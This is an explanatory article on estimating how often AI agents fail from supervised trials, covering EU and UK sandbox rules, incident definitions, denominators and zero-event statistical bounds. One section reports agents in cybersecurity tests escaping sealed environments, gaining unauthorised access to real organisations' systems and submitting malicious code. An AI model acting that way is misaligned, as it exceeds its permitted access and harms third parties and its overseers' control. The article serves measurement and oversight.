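# Estimating how often AI agents fail from supervised real-world trials

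## Supervised trials and the data they produce

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with real effects, such as sending a prescription, editing files or driving a car. Before releasing an agent widely, a company may try it on real users and tasks while people check its work or stand ready to stop it. Companies and regulators can then use the record of the trial to estimate how often the agent will fail after release, and how often it will cause harm. The estimate is difficult because the people supervising the trial prevent some of the harms the agent would otherwise cause.

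Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and an accountant checks each payment before the money leaves the account. After 1,000 payments, nobody has lost any money. The company wants to drop the checks and asks how often the agent would then cause a loss. The record of zero losses is evidence about the agent and the accountant together. If the accountant blocked twelve payments to the wrong supplier, the agent alone would have made at least those twelve errors. If the accountant blocked none, the agent looks much better, but it may have handled only easy invoices from long-standing suppliers, and 1,000 payments are too few to reliably reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000. If nobody logged the blocked payments, the company cannot tell whether the agent made few errors or the accountant caught them.

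In a supervised real-world trial, an agent performs real tasks for a limited time and within a limited scope, while people review its actions or can stop them. Examples include a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah and automated cars with a safety driver at the wheel. Open deployment is general use after the trial, without the trial's supervision or its limits on users and tasks. The European Union's AI Act has a similar concept, "testing in real-world conditions". The amended text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather "reliable and robust data" and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

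Some trials take place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority lets selected firms test a product under agreed conditions, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Companies can also run supervised trials outside a sandbox, and a sandbox does not have to include one. The second phase of the AI Airlock, a sandbox run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), involved seven products, but four took part only in round-table workshops, according to the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

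### Benchmarks, simulations and monitoring after release

In a benchmark test, an agent works through a fixed set of tasks and the tester scores the results. In a simulation, the agent acts in a model of its surroundings, such as a city of computer-generated streets. Both are easy to repeat and can't hurt anyone, but the people who build them decide which difficulties the agent will meet. Monitoring after release covers whatever tasks users bring, and any harm falls on those users. A supervised trial also uses real tasks, but someone is in a position to limit the harm.

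An experiment in the AI Airlock shows that constructed cases can make a system look more reliable, and its safeguards more useful, than they are in practice. TORTUS, which makes software that transcribes medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes, tested two safeguards on just under 500 consultations, mostly simulated ones from public datasets, and then on real consultations. One safeguard, the Context Guardrail, screens the extra text that a clinician can type in and blocks instructions that fall outside the product's purpose. It worked well on the constructed cases, where TORTUS had planted such instructions, but had little effect in real use, where clinicians rarely enter them. The other safeguard, the Shell, compares each piece of the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites whatever lacks support. Based on the precision scores in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase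 2 Case Study Report* (2026), unsupported text made up 0.2% of the pieces in the constructed cases with the Shell running, and 1.1% in real ones, more than five times as much.

TORTUS obtained real-world results from a shadow run, in which a system receives real inputs but its output has no effect. A shadow run is safer than a trial and works well for a system that writes a single document, but less well for an agent with a long task. If the agent proposes to email a supplier and nobody sends the email, no reply arrives, and the agent's next step no longer resembles the one it would have taken in real use.

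The labels given to trials are a poor guide to how they were run. The MHRA calls its workshops "simulation", and it uses "real-world testing" to mean testing on retrospective or synthetic data, or using a product separately from decisions that affect patients. Readers who see a "real-world" failure rate should check whether the system's actions took effect.

### Three forms of supervision

Under approval before action, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. This leaves the most complete record, since every proposed action is logged and can be counted. If the system keeps both the agent's proposal and the final version, an analyst can also count the rejections and corrections. However, errors that the supervisor approved are logged as successes, and only later harm or a second check will expose them. Hurried and careful approvals also look the same in the log. Participants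 in the MHRA workshops considered logging review time and the depth of edits as indirect signs of attention.

When people review actions afterwards, the actions have already had their effects, so the record can contain real incidents as well as failures. A failure is a departure from what the task or its rules required, whether or not harm follows. The record's value depends on which cases the reviewers saw. A random sample supports an estimate for all of the agent's work, but a set of cases selected because they looked suspicious does not by itself. TORTUS allows review of suspicious cases, in addition to requiring clinicians to check every note before filing it. When a note's automated score falls below a threshold, a clinical administrator can look at the note and its transcript, but administrators do not see faulty notes that scored well. The company deletes the material as soon as the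 review is over, and after 14 days at most. This protects patients' privacy but prevents anyone from re-examining a case later with a better definition of error.

A supervisor may instead monitor the agent as it works, with the power to stop it. Examples are a safety driver in an automated car and an operator who can freeze an agent's access to a bank account. These trials record the total hours or miles and each intervention, meaning each time the supervisor blocks, corrects or takes over from the agent. They don't record whether each action was correct. An hour without interventions may mean that the agent did well or that the supervisor missed something. An intervention also prevents anyone from seeing whether harm would have followed.

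Many trials could sensibly mix these arrangements. The accountant might approve every payment above £5,000, check a sample of the smaller ones the next morning and keep a switch that freezes the account. A single error count from such a trial would be hard to interpret, because errors in small and large payments had different chances of being caught. The log therefore has to record which check applied to each action.

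### The European Union's sandboxes and real-world tests

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for trials inside sandboxes under Article 57 and outside them under Article 60. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended both articles in July 2026. New provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

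Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. An amendment postponed this deadline by a year. It also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, to open an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises. In May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

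A company that enters a sandbox agrees on a plan with the authority, covering objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. If the trial will involve real users, the plan must include a real-world testing plan. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, which becomes public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. Each national authority must also send the AI Office and the European AI Board an annual report that covers incidents, among other topics, and must publish the report or an abstract online. The first annual report is due a year after the sandbox opens, so a sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will not have to submit one until August 2028.

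Article 57 does not require the annual reports to state how much the AI systems were used, so an authority could list three incidents without revealing whether they occurred in 300 tasks or 300,000. The Commission still has to settle the detailed rules on monitoring and exit reports, and could use them to ask for this figure. A company that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, which encourages it to disclose failures, but it remains liable for damage to third parties, which discourages disclosure.

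Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes. The Act's high-risk category includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The 2026 amendment extended the article to AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. For other products, such as vehicles and aircraft, member states may allow real-world tests under their own frameworks. To use Article 60, a provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more.

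Several of Article 60's conditions affect the data. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test, so every Article 60 trial is supervised. People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, which makes it hard to test an agent on tasks with irreversible effects, and those tasks may matter most after release. Except in some law-enforcement tests, participants must give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time and ask for permanent deletion of their personal data, so an unhappy participant can remove some of the evidence.

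The provider has to report an incident only if it counts as a "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property. It must then reduce the risk at once, or suspend or end the test. It must also notify the authority of the final outcomes. If a supervisor catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, no serious incident has occurred and the provider does not have to report it. Such near misses are often the most informative events in a short trial, but the records can stay in the company's own files. So far the EU has mostly produced rules for trials, and the public reports that could include failure counts are still to come for nearly all member states.

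### AI Live Testing and the AI Airlock

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing for financial firms it describes as ready to use AI in live markets. It began working with the first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, in October 2025. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026). Their projects include agentic payments, in which an AI agent makes payments on a customer's behalf. The FCA and Advai, an AI-testing company, help the firms with risk management and live monitoring. The FCA's announcement does not mention an incident-reporting duty like the one in Article 60.

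Firms and other organisations had raised the problem of measurement before the scheme began. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) draws on 67 responses. Some respondents asked whether a firm should release a model at 90% accuracy or wait for 95%, and whether a model that works in the laboratory still works with real customers. A few worried about rare but severe events, whose probabilities are hard to test.

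The FCA has so far published lessons from the scheme. Its *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from AI Live Testing. In November, the FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), before it had published an evaluation of the trials. That evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's page on the scheme. The FCA has promised a report but has not specified that it will include failure counts or the amount of use behind them.

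The MHRA's AI Airlock began with a pilot of four products, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) presents case studies, lessons and recommendations. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 according to the programme report, but the MHRA's web page, *AI Airlock*, gives its completion date as May 2026. A third phase opened on 6 October 2026 and will focus on overseeing AI medical devices once they are in use.

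Participants in the second phase designed their test plans with the MHRA, ran the tests and wrote up the results themselves. Unlike the other schemes' documents, the published case studies attach failure rates to a stated unit. TORTUS counted "scope drift", meaning unsupported text that could plausibly influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. In real consultations, drift affected 2.9% of the pieces of text in the notes without the Shell and 1.3% with it. The MHRA's own report gives rates per note, with out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. These higher figures are compatible with TORTUS's. If a note has about 17 pieces of text and the faulty ones fall independently of each other, a rate of 2.9% per piece puts at least one in 39% of notes, and 1.3% puts at least one in 20%.

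These figures describe the software's notes before clinicians corrected them, so they are closer to an unsupervised failure rate than most trial data are. The study did not measure how often patients came to harm, and TORTUS is a borderline case of an agent because it only drafts documents. The company does not routinely store clinical data and could not describe the real consultations in detail, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether other clinics should expect the same rates.

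TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* describes a shadow run of more than 130,000 consultations between September and December 2025. As described, these were consultations in which the company's detector had already found unsupported claims. A failure rate calculated from them would therefore apply only to flagged notes. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would also require the number of consultations that the detector had passed.

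## What counts as an incident, and per how much use

TORTUS's software had a much higher failure rate per note than per piece of text, although both figures can describe the same performance. A failure rate depends on what people count as an event and how they measure use. A company should settle both before a trial begins, because afterwards it can choose the version that makes its agent look best.

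### One wrong payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. Two of its suppliers have similar names, and the agent submits a payment to the wrong one. This is a failure even if nobody loses money.

The accountant may spot the wrong name and block the payment. If she misses it, the bank may reject the payment because the name and account number don't match, or the money may come back because the supplier has closed the account. In each case the failure is a near miss, meaning it would have caused an incident if a person, a safeguard or chance had not prevented it. If the money arrives and the supplier refuses to return it, the company has an incident, an event in which the agent's conduct caused harm above a stated threshold.

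The company has to choose the threshold and when to apply it. For example, it might count any loss above €100 that remains 60 days after the payment. If the supplier returns the money within a week and the company pays only €30 in bank charges, the event is a near miss, but with a threshold of €10 it would be an incident. Without a fixed date, the same payment could count as an incident on Friday and a near miss on Monday, when the refund arrives. Under the 60-day rule, the company also cannot finish its count on the last day of the trial.

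Some failures are neither near misses nor incidents. If the agent pays the right supplier but files the payment under the wrong budget heading, it has broken a rule, but nobody would have lost €100 even if the mistake had never been corrected.

The company also needs a rule for mistakes that the agent corrects itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows computer engineering in defining an error as a deviation in a system's state and a failure as a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. By that standard, an agent that enters a wrong account number and fixes it before submitting the payment has made an error but has not failed. Where an accountant approves every payment, the company can sensibly count failures at submission.

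An agent that crashes and restarts from a saved state can make the same payment again. If it pays one invoice five times, the company could log one failure or five. The company should record both the number of payments and their common cause, because five payments from one crash are weaker evidence of unreliability than five separate mistakes.

### The OECD's definitions and the AI Act's "serious incident"

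The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial losses count as harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum loss. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

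The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the Dublin company loses €4,800 and can easily absorb it, the event is an incident under the OECD's definition but very unlikely to be a serious incident under the Act.

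It is hard to decide when a financial loss counts as a serious incident. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a machine better than money in an account. The Commission also considers the effect on people's livelihoods, so if the agent ran the payroll and sent a worker's wages to a stranger, the case for a serious incident would be stronger than for another misdirected payment of the same amount.

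| Outcome of the wrong payment | Company's €100 threshold | OECD | Serious incident under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant blocks it | Near miss | Hazard | No |
| The supplier returns it, and the company pays €30 in charges | Near miss | Incident | No |
| The company loses €4,800 | Incident | Incident | Very unlikely |
| A worker loses €4,800 in wages and cannot pay her rent | Incident | Incident | Possible |

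Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that probably excludes an invoice agent. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models classed as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Act, providers of AI medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so a count of AI Act reports would leave out injuries to patients.

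The OECD's definition also includes harm from intentional misuse, while the Commission's would limit reports to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both include indirect harm. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the Commission counts the resulting injury, even though the doctor made the final decision. A company running a supervised trial therefore can't exclude an incident just because the supervisor approved the action.

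Researchers define "incident" differently too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes only events that cause harm, such as unauthorised purchases. If the accountant blocked twelve wrong payments and missed one that cost €4,800, the trial had thirteen incidents by Wei and Heim's definition, one by the OECD's and probably none by the AI Act's.

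### Events divided by exposure

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use observed. A company can measure exposure in actions, tasks, users or hours, and its choice can change which of two agents has the higher rate. The invented log below covers one month of work by two payment agents. Agent A pays single invoices and takes about five actions for each. Agent B settles a supplier's whole account for the month, which takes about 30 actions.

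| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 20 | 30 |
| Actions | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Users | 50 | 100 |
| Hours of work | 500 | 600 |
| **Wrong payments per 1,000 actions** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Per 100 tasks** | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Per user** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Per 100 hours** | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Agent B looks better per action and per user, and Agent A looks better per task and per hour. Agent B makes more mistakes per hour because it works faster, taking 50 actions an hour to Agent A's 20. Agent A makes more mistakes per user partly because each of its users gives it 40 tasks, compared with 10 for Agent B.

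The comparison per task is misleading because Agent B's tasks contain six times as many actions. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n actions contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rates in the log, Agent B would fail on 3.0% of 30-action tasks and Agent A on 5.8%. By the same formula, a per-task failure rate measured on short tasks underestimates the rate on long ones. Agent B would fail on 0.5% of five-action tasks and 26% of 300-action tasks.

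Rates per action can mislead because mistakes in a long task are rarely independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude, an AI model, trace the origins of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. One early mistake can therefore spoil dozens of later actions, so the rate depends on whether the analyst counts only the mistake or all its consequences.

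Failure can also inflate the amount of use recorded. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80. An agent that keeps retrying adds harmless actions to the denominator, so its incident rate per action may fall even as it has more trouble completing the task.

To estimate harm, it often makes more sense to count only the actions that change something outside the agent. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside it. It renamed its own account and sent a message to the wrong person. Both were mistakes, so the error rate was 2 in 98 per action but 2 in 2 per outside change. For the invoice agent, the equivalent count is the number of payments it submits. The company should also publish total actions, tasks and hours so that others can calculate the rate that suits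 their use.

### Agents that reached real systems during safety tests

In 2026, several organisations found that agents had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases show how much an incident rate can depend on the denominator, although the tests were not supervised trials of ordinary tasks.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, searched its past tests for cases in which a model had reached the open internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Four runs affected the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs. The rate was 2.1 incidents, or 4.3 affected runs, per 100,000 runs.

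Both parts of the fraction later changed. The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of tests, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. Four in about 141,000 runs is one in 35,000, and adding the missed runs to the total lowers that rate slightly. The two rates use different units, because the 481 million transcripts include separate logs for subagents, the helper agents that a model can start during a run.

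The right denominator depends on the question. To learn how an agent behaves when it can reach outside systems, an analyst should count only the runs in which it could. No other run could have ended in a breach, however the agent was inclined to behave, so including those runs would make the agent look safer because it was isolated. The analyst should include all runs to learn how often Anthropic's testing as a whole leads to a breach, since isolating agents is part of how the company tests. A company faces the same choice if its payment agent spends half its time on read-only tasks. Those tasks can't lose money, and they provide little evidence of what would happen if the agent could make payments in every task.

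Runs with internet access also differ from each other. Anthropic found that all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and that each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If most of the other runs were much shorter, a rate per run would understate the risk of a long run.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a simpler denominator because it had deliberately given every agent internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI treated the whole episode as one security incident. The rate per 100 runs is 0.8 incidents, 8.2 affected runs or 15.6 actions, depending on what is counted. AISI found no real-world harm, so a definition that requires harm would give no incidents.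 There would still be at least one near miss, because a human maintainer refused malicious code that an agent had submitted to an open-source project.

The overall rate also combines very different rates for individual models. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 were affected (21%), as was one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). None of the 44 runs with the other five models were affected. The affected runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the model would do this than nine independent runs would be.

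METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR (2026) did not give the number of runs with that statement. Finding no events in 50 million runs would be much stronger evidence that such hacking is rare than finding none in 50.

### From the event to the record

An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, judges it reportable and reports it. Suppose an agent causes 100 incidents. People notice 60, judge half of them reportable, and report 70% of those, so the record contains 21 incidents. If better monitoring raises the number noticed to 80, the record grows by a third, to 28, even though the agent still causes 100 incidents.

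Some events are much easier to notice than others. A car crash usually leaves visible damage, but a wrong ledger entry may look like any other. Reviewers overlook some errors even when checking for them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. AISI discovered its incident after its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

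Whether an event is reportable depends on the definition. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He concludes that the case was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act will generally give providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, so an incident they never notice has no deadline.

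People may also choose not to report an event they know is reportable. Wei and Heim observe that the prospect of fines can discourage voluntary reporting, and that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability.

Drug safety researchers have measured the combined effect of these filters. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies that compared the estimated number of reactions with the number reported. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, three reports would correspond to about 50 events. Wei and Heim cite a much higher reporting rate in aviation, where an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, three reports would correspond to three or four events. A company can't assume either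 figure holds for an AI agent, so it has to find out what share of incidents its own records capture.

### Public incident databases

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, list cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched them for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) in June 2026, when they held 1,505 and 2,249 records, and identified 695 incidents involving agents. The researchers also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, and found 23 more incidents that qualified. If the same share of all 2,775 records qualifies, the search missed about 228 incidents.

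These databases can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because they don't record how much people used the agents. Suppose a database gains 50 agent incidents one year and 100 the next. The recorded rate doubled if use stayed the same, but it fell by half if agents performed one million tasks in the first year and four million in the second. Changes in press coverage could also cause the increase, since the entries rely on media reports. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, which limits what outsiders can learn about the causes.

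### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

When two sources have recorded the same kind of event, the overlap between them can indicate how many events both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after its use in counting wild animals. The estimate is:

total = first count × second count ÷ overlap

Suppose supplier complaints reveal 40 incidents involving the invoice agent and a separate audit reveals 30, with 12 appearing in both. The audit therefore found 12 of the 40 incidents that suppliers complained about, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two sources together recorded 58, so they missed about 42. Over 50,000 payments, the estimated rate would be 2.0 incidents per 1,000 payments, compared with 1.2 if only the recorded incidents were counted.

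The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so that an incident's appearance in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. This assumption often fails because both sources are more likely to catch large losses. Suppose there were 50 large incidents and 50 small ones, and each source caught 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones. Each source would then record 50 incidents, with an expected overlap of 34, which gives an estimate of 74 instead of 100. Calculating the total separately for large and small incidents would fix the problem in this case, but only because the company knows that incident size caused the extra overlap. The estimate can also be too high if the auditors skip payments that suppliers have already complained about, because that reduces the overlap.

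Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title across the two public databases and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with six in both. They used the small overlap to show that neither database gave adequate coverage alone. Applying the formula to these counts gives a total of about 53, compared with the 30 distinct incidents listed. The estimate would rise to 64 with one match fewer and fall to 46 with one more. Because both databases draw on media reports, a widely covered incident is likely to appear in both, which would make 53 too low. Incidents that never reached the press had little chance of entering either database, and the overlap can't show how many there were.

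## Estimating a rate from few events or none

Suppose a company finds no incidents in 1,000 payments made by its agent. This doesn't prove that the agent's true incident rate is zero. An agent that causes an incident once in 1,000 payments on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without one, and an agent that averages one in 500 has a 14% chance. However, a record with no incidents can make high rates implausible.

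### The zero-event bound and the rule of three

The simplest model treats tasks as independent trials, each with the same probability p of an event. The number of events in n tasks then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k events is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. The probability of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

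p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no events occur in n tasks, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 1.2% after 250 tasks, 0.30% after 1,000 and 0.24% after 1,250. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation, the "rule of three", to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

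The 95% means that if many companies ran trials and calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of the bounds would be too low. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below its bound, because calculating that requires some prior view of how good the agent is.

The bound also covers only recorded incidents. In the earlier example of under-reporting, 21 of every 100 incidents were recorded. If the same share applied here, the bound for all incidents would rise to 1.4% after 1,000 payments with no recorded incidents.

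### When a few events occur

If the trial produces k events, the upper bound is the event rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. A spreadsheet can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

| Events in 1,000 tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
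| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |

A two-sided 95% interval has a lower limit as well as an upper one, with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For three events in 1,000 tasks, it runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the trial can't distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,500 tasks from one that fails once in 120. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't work with so few events. With three events its lower limit is negative, and with none its margin of error is zero.

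Researchers have started to use exact bounds to decide whether agents are ready for use. *CORE-RL* (2026) treats a control policy as deployable only if the upper bound on its failure probability is below a threshold chosen in advance. A company has to choose both the threshold, based on how much risk it will accept, and the confidence level, based on how much statistical uncertainty it will accept.

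*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a method for checking whether an agent still works after a change. The proof that this method will rarely pass an agent that doesn't meet the required standard uses the exact interval. In practice, the method uses the Wilson interval, which is usually a close approximation but lacks the same guarantee.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies an exact bound to agents that pass uncertain cases to a human. In its test on 375 held-out clinical cases, the bound covers only the cases that the agent handled alone. The estimate for the whole system also depends on the human reviewers' success rate, which the method assumes. The agent's interval could therefore be narrow even if the reviewers' success rate is very uncertain.

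Some failures, such as a monitoring agent shutting down the wrong server, can happen at any moment, so it is more natural to count hours than tasks. The Poisson model assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, so the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/t. After 500 hours without an event, the bound is 0.6 events per 100 hours. The same calculation gives the number of miles an automated car must drive to demonstrate a given level of safety.

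### How many tasks a claim needs

A company can rearrange the formula before the trial to calculate how many tasks it needs. The table shows the number required for the 95% upper bound to fall below a target rate.

| Target rate | No events | One event | Two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

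At 1,000 tasks a week, it takes three weeks without an event to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and almost six years for a rate below 1 in 100,000.

These are the minimum trial sizes, which work only if no event occurs, and even a good agent can easily have one. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without an event. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A company that plans for the minimum should decide in advance how far it will extend the trial if one event occurs.

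*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, aims to show that one kind of interface keeps the probability of damage below 1%. By the rule of three, this takes a few hundred runs under each condition.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures favors a lower failure rate over a higher one. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful output is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to decide between them. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that existing safety benchmarks can be large enough for common harms but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

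### Adding what people already believe

A company may want to know how likely it is that the next 1,000 payments will cause no losses. A Bayesian analysis can estimate this probability, but it needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the trial. A common choice is Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* tasks. After *k* events in *n* tasks, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with a mean of (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

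The table shows the effect of four priors after 1,000 tasks without an event. If the prior is right, there is a 95% probability that the agent's event rate is below the value in the last column.

| Prior | Expected rate before | Expected rate after | 95th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Beta(2, 198) | 1% | 0.17% | 0.40% |
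| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

Statisticians often use the first two priors to express ignorance, but one gives an expected rate twice as high as the other. A few events in the data would narrow this gap, because they would show roughly where the rate lies.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a stronger prior can lower the upper bound on a rate. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95th percentile of the posterior is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

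Most of that improvement comes from the prior. The Beta distribution that fits their two statements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), also implies about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million. A doctor could agree with both statements and still reject this. Anyone using a prior for an agent should check what it implies about very low rates, because trials without failures can do little to correct it there.

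Winkler and colleagues prefer a full distribution to an upper bound because a high estimate is not always the cautious one. One of them had a baby who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The supposedly conservative rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

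Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a similar method for software that runs continuously. They assumed a constant failure rate and expressed prior beliefs about it as a Gamma distribution, which plays the same role for the Poisson model as the Beta does for the binomial. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours, and so an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. By the same reasoning, a company that has seen 1,000 payments without a loss should expect about an even chance of a loss in the next 1,000.

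Some aircraft systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of another billion. Anyone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

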